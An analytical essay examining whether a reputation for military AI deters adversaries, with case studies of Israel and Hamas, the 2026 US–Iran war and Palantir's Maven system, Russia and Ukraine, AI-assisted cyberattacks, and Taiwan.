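In May 2021, Israel fought an 11-day war against Hamas that it called Operation Guardian of the Walls. The Israeli military was soon promoting its use of AI in the war, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*. A senior officer called the campaign the army's first of its kind and the new technology a "force multiplier", according to a later Jerusalem Post article. The Israeli researcher Liran Antebi told the technology news site CTech that the army had revealed that it produced 200 good targets in 12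 days, work that had previously taken a year. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* urges caution about such claims because the systems are highly classified and outsiders know little about what they contributed.

According to INSS's *The Cognitive Campaign in Operation Guardian of the Walls* (2021), one message Israel wanted Hamas to take from the war was that Hamas was wasting its resources on projects that a technologically superior Israel would destroy in every round of fighting. The main project was a tunnel network, and Israel said it had destroyed more than 100 kilometers of it.

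Israeli leaders thought Operation Guardian of the Walls had deterred Hamas. Rosset's *Operation Guardian of the Walls as a watershed moment in Hamas' strategy* collects their statements. In June 2021, Aharon Haliva, who later became head of military intelligence, said the operation could bring five years of calm. A year after the operation, the head of the intelligence research division said that Hamas now realized "we have a huge advantage". In June 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told parliament that Hamas had fired no rockets since the operation because Israel's power had "changed the equation". On October 7 of that year, Hamas led an invasion of southern Israel in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

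Israel had misread the quiet that followed its 2021 war with Hamas. In letters that the Israeli army later captured in Gaza, Hamas's leaders told each other they had won. Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, wrote that the group's "legendary power" had shattered Israel's image. In July 2021, a senior Hamas figure told Iranian officers in Beirut that the main tunnel network was undamaged and that command and communications had worked throughout the war. Hamas's military wing argued in a document that Israel relied on its air force at the expense of its other forces and would collapse if several enemies attacked at once.

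Hamas had reason to exaggerate its success. Within weeks of the war, Sinwar and two commanders were asking Iran for $20 million a month for two years, and Iran had more reason to fund a movement that seemed to have won. The published papers may also be a skewed selection, because the Israeli army seized them and an Israeli institute chose which to publish. But Hamas's later behavior fits the papers, and they are the best evidence available on how an adversary judged a state known for military AI.

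The letters that Rosset quotes discuss tunnels, air power, allies and morale, but none mentions AI. Hamas may have had a low opinion of Israel's AI, or it may have paid attention only to the bombing and not to how Israel chose its targets. Either way, the publicity about Israel's AI doesn't seem to have given Sinwar a reason for caution.

Yahya Sinwar's plans suggest why more fear of Israeli technology might not have stopped him. *Instructions Given by Yahya al-Sinwar for the October 7, 2023 Attack* (Shiri, Iserovich and Karo) describes orders that he wrote by hand in August 2022. Hamas units were to move around near the fence for weeks before the attack, until the Israelis took it for routine. He expected the opening phase at the border to take 10 to 15 minutes, and allowed six to ten hours to secure what his men had seized before Israel recovered. *Yahya Sinwar’s Plan for the Invasion of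 Israel* (Shiri and Iserovich) describes a second document from the same day, in which he planned for 10,000 fighters, called the campaign "a battle of life or death" and wrote that Israel would use every weapon it had, perhaps even a nuclear bomb.

Sinwar therefore expected terrible punishment and attacked anyway. The AI that Israel had advertised was mainly useful for punishment, because it helped the air force find more targets in Gaza. Deterrence by denial would have required him to expect the attack to fail at the fence, but he expected to get through in minutes. Poast and Reiter describe this kind of attacker, who thinks he can take what he wants before the defender can use its strength. He also placed enormous value on what he hoped to gain, and no lead in AI would have reduced that value.

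Israel was more impressed by its own technology than Hamas was. An army investigation cited by Shiri and colleagues found that Israeli agencies had doubted Hamas could mount a large invasion. They were overconfident about the border barrier and thought intelligence and firepower would make up for having fewer soldiers there. A defender that believes in its own reputation may cut the forces it needs to stop an attack.

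Hamas's allies were more restrained. In June 2022, Sinwar wrote that Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement Iran supports, had lost senior commanders and absorbed hundreds of attacks in Syria, yet remained "measured and calm". He thought they were mostly concerned with protecting Iran and its nuclear program. When Hamas attacked, Hezbollah fired across the border but didn't launch the invasion from the north that Sinwar had hoped for. Israeli military power may well have deterred that invasion, but the letters give no way to separate the effect of AI from that of Israel's aircraft, its nuclear weapons or the prospect of another ruinous war in Lebanon.

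### Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the dead included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Washington Post partly credited AI for this pace, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

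The outbreak of this war doesn't test whether American AI deters adversaries, because Iran didn't start it. If confidence in AI made Washington more willing to attack, the American lead in AI had an effect that the claim about deterrence leaves out. O'Connor reports that the administration put unprecedented faith in these systems, which is suggestive but doesn't show that it went to war because of them.

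The war can show whether an adversary stops attacking after it has experienced American AI. Iran did not stop in the first weeks. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports Iranian hits on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states. These are parts of the battle network that supplies software such as Maven with data and carries out its recommendations, so a state with weaker AI can still attack the sensors its enemy's AI depends on.

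A ceasefire began on April 8. In White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), the administration announced that the operation had crushed the Iranian threat and left the regime "desperate, dejected, and in denial". It counted more than 13,000 targets struck. It also counted over 700 ballistic missiles and 1,000 attack drones intercepted, which shows how far Iran had been from holding back. If the strikes had restored deterrence, Iranian attacks should have ended or become rare once the ceasefire held. News reports from the following months describe something else:

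- **June:** The two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Late in the month, Iran fired missiles and drones at American military sites in Kuwait and Bahrain after American attacks, according to Ynetnews' *Iran's IRGC launches missile, drone strikes on US military sites in Kuwait* (2026). The United States struck again after an Iranian drone hit an oil tanker.
- **July:** Iran hit American military sites in the Gulf, and President Trump declared the ceasefire "over", as Scripps News' *Trump says ceasefire ‘over’ as Iran launches Gulf attacks on US bases* (2026) reports.
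- **September:** A new round of fighting began with American raids. After attempted missile attacks on naval vessels, the United States destroyed three Iranian tankers. Al-Monitor's *US military says destroys Iranian oil tankers after missile attacks* (2026) describes the two sides as deadlocked, with Iran keeping a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.
- **November:** Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed two drone attacks on Bahrain within three days, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Bahrain said its air defenses had defeated both.

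Iran kept attacking, so the strikes did not restore deterrence in general. ABC News notes that the fighting has not returned to its early intensity, and the strikes may have persuaded Iran to limit its attacks. But Iran had also lost many of its missiles and drones, the US Navy was blockading its ports, and Iran could put pressure on the world economy by threatening a few tankers. Any of these could explain the smaller attacks, even if Iranian leaders never considered American software.

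Iranian officials certainly knew about American and Israeli military AI. In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the United States and Israel had used AI as an "instrument of aggression" in the wars of 2025 and 2026. Diplomats have reason to stress whatever makes the enemy look bad, so this is weak evidence of what commanders in Tehran believed. But if the commanders believed that AI made American strikes faster and more numerous, that didn't make them stop fighting.

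The other conditions for deterrence were largely missing. One of Schelling's conditions is reassurance, but a government whose leader has just died in an air raid has little reason to think that restraint will protect it. Iran may also have doubted American resolve. By November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm losses. An Iranian leader could be impressed by Maven and still expect American voters to tire of the war first, as Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi had expected.

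Iran could also see the limits of fast targeting. In July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", yet Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. AI can help a military get through its target list faster, but if the enemy is still willing to fight at the end of the list, the threat of more strikes becomes somewhat weaker.

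The system's failures also became public during the war. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but according to media reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Such an error makes the attacker look less competent and damages its support abroad, but it might also help deterrence by making an adversary fear more of the same.

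Some analysts nevertheless credit AI with a deterrent effect in this conflict. TRENDS's *Beyond Missile Deterrence* argues that states now practice "digital deterrence" by showing that they can disrupt an enemy's systems and defend their own. It also argues that better surveillance strengthens deterrence because attackers expect to get caught, but warns that the same systems could encourage states to strike first. The paper gives no case in which Iran considered an attack and dropped it because of Israeli or American AI.

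By the end of November, Iran was trying to deter new American strikes by threatening American-linked AI data centers in the Middle East. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would attack them if Trump ordered such strikes. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quotes him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." The threat is believable because Iran had already struck other data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*. Rezaei clearly thinks AI matters a great deal to the United States, and he treats that as a reason to threaten American companies' expensive data centers within range of Iranian missiles.

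### Russia and Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and is still fighting there, even though Ukraine has had years of help from Western technology companies and has become known for its drones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage for Ukraine. That advantage may have saved a good deal of territory and discouraged particular Russian assaults. But Russia's continued fighting is weak evidence of whether a reputation for better AI could have prevented the invasion, because Ukraine had no such reputation in early 2022 and because making an invader stop (compellence) is harder than deterrence.

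In August 2026, NATO announced that its own version of the Maven Smart System was fully operational. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people had used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, where headquarters tested it for following events and making decisions faster. These reports are evidence that NATO has adopted the software, but they don't show that Russia has noticed it, fears it or has changed any plans because of it.

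Any Russian reaction would be hard to detect. Russia had not invaded a NATO member before August 2026, and the alliance's nuclear weapons and promise of collective defense were already strong reasons not to. If Russia doesn't invade a NATO member in 2027, those reasons will still be enough to explain why. A change in how Russia uses its forces near NATO's borders would be more informative, especially if Russian officers connected it with Maven, but four months is too short to expect one. For now, the adoption of Maven provides no evidence for or against the claim.

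### Cyberattacks

In autumn 2026, three governments reported more attacks by people using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in such attacks from September on, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

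By then, anyone who followed the news knew that American laboratories were ahead in using AI to find software flaws. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview's abilities public in April. The figures can't show that the American reputation failed to deter hackers.

Many of the attackers are criminals. A gang that steals customer records worries mostly about arrest, not about how its country's armed forces compare with America's. The totals could therefore rise even if the reputation deterred governments. For example, state-backed attacks might fall from 100 a month to 60 because foreign governments fear American retaliation, while cheaper tools let criminals increase theirs from 200 to 600. The total would more than double, from 300 to 660, even though deterrence had prevented 40 percent of state-backed attacks.

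Nobody can sort the real attacks into these two groups with much confidence, because hackers route their work through other people's computers and some governments hire or tolerate criminals. This uncertainty makes the statistics less reliable. It also weakens deterrence by punishment, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, even from a victim with excellent AI.

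Attackers also don't need models anywhere near the frontier. The British agency found that they were combining automated tools with cheap open models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to better ones. It judged the attacks to be faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Whether America leads by six months or two years makes no difference to a hacker whose old, free model is good enough to break into a badly protected hospital. If the lead helps here, it will probably be by denial, once defenders have used the best models to find and fix the flaws in their own systems.

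Some attackers use the leading state's own AI products. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. That user presumably thought well of American AI, and responded by using it. Iran and the United States were already at war, so the episode isn't a failure to deter a first attack. But it illustrates that an adversary impressed by American AI may be able to subscribe to it, which isn't possible with most other military technology, such as the stealth bombers of 1991.

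### Taiwan

China went seven decades without invading Taiwan before any country had advanced military AI, and its older reasons for restraint, such as nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of the sea crossing, still apply. Supporters of the claim could count the fact that China still has not invaded as the most important success of AI deterrence, but those older reasons could also explain it.

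The period in which AI could have made a difference is also very short. The Pentagon's current AI strategy dates from January 2026, and American forces first used AI on a large scale against another state's military only a few weeks later. Even counting from 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, fear of American AI might plausibly have restrained Beijing for only about four years. By the earlier calculation, that many quiet years should barely change anyone's opinion.

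During those years, the Trump administration also negotiated with Xi Jinping over trade and AI, Taiwan bought drones and missiles, and the United States went to war with Iran. In mid-November 2026, three American aircraft carrier groups were in the Middle East, according to ABC News. One was led by the USS George Washington, which is normally based in Japan. China didn't use the opportunity to invade Taiwan. That could be because American software made up for the missing ships, as a believer in AI deterrence might say, but it could just as easily be because Beijing had no plan to invade this year, or because it thought the three carriers could return before an invasion was over.

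A future Chinese attack would be almost as hard to interpret. If China invaded in 2028, outsiders might not know whether its leaders had dismissed American AI or had feared it so much that they attacked before the gap could widen. A more convincing demonstration of American AI might have prevented an attack by leaders who dismissed it, but it would have made leaders who feared it attack sooner.

Evidence that American AI has deterred China from attacking would have to come from inside the Chinese government. It might be a record of a meeting at which Xi postponed an operation because his generals no longer trusted their networks against American AI, or a war plan that officers rewrote for that reason. Any such documents are likely to stay secret for a long time. Israel obtained Sinwar's letters only after the attack they describe, by fighting its way into Gaza.
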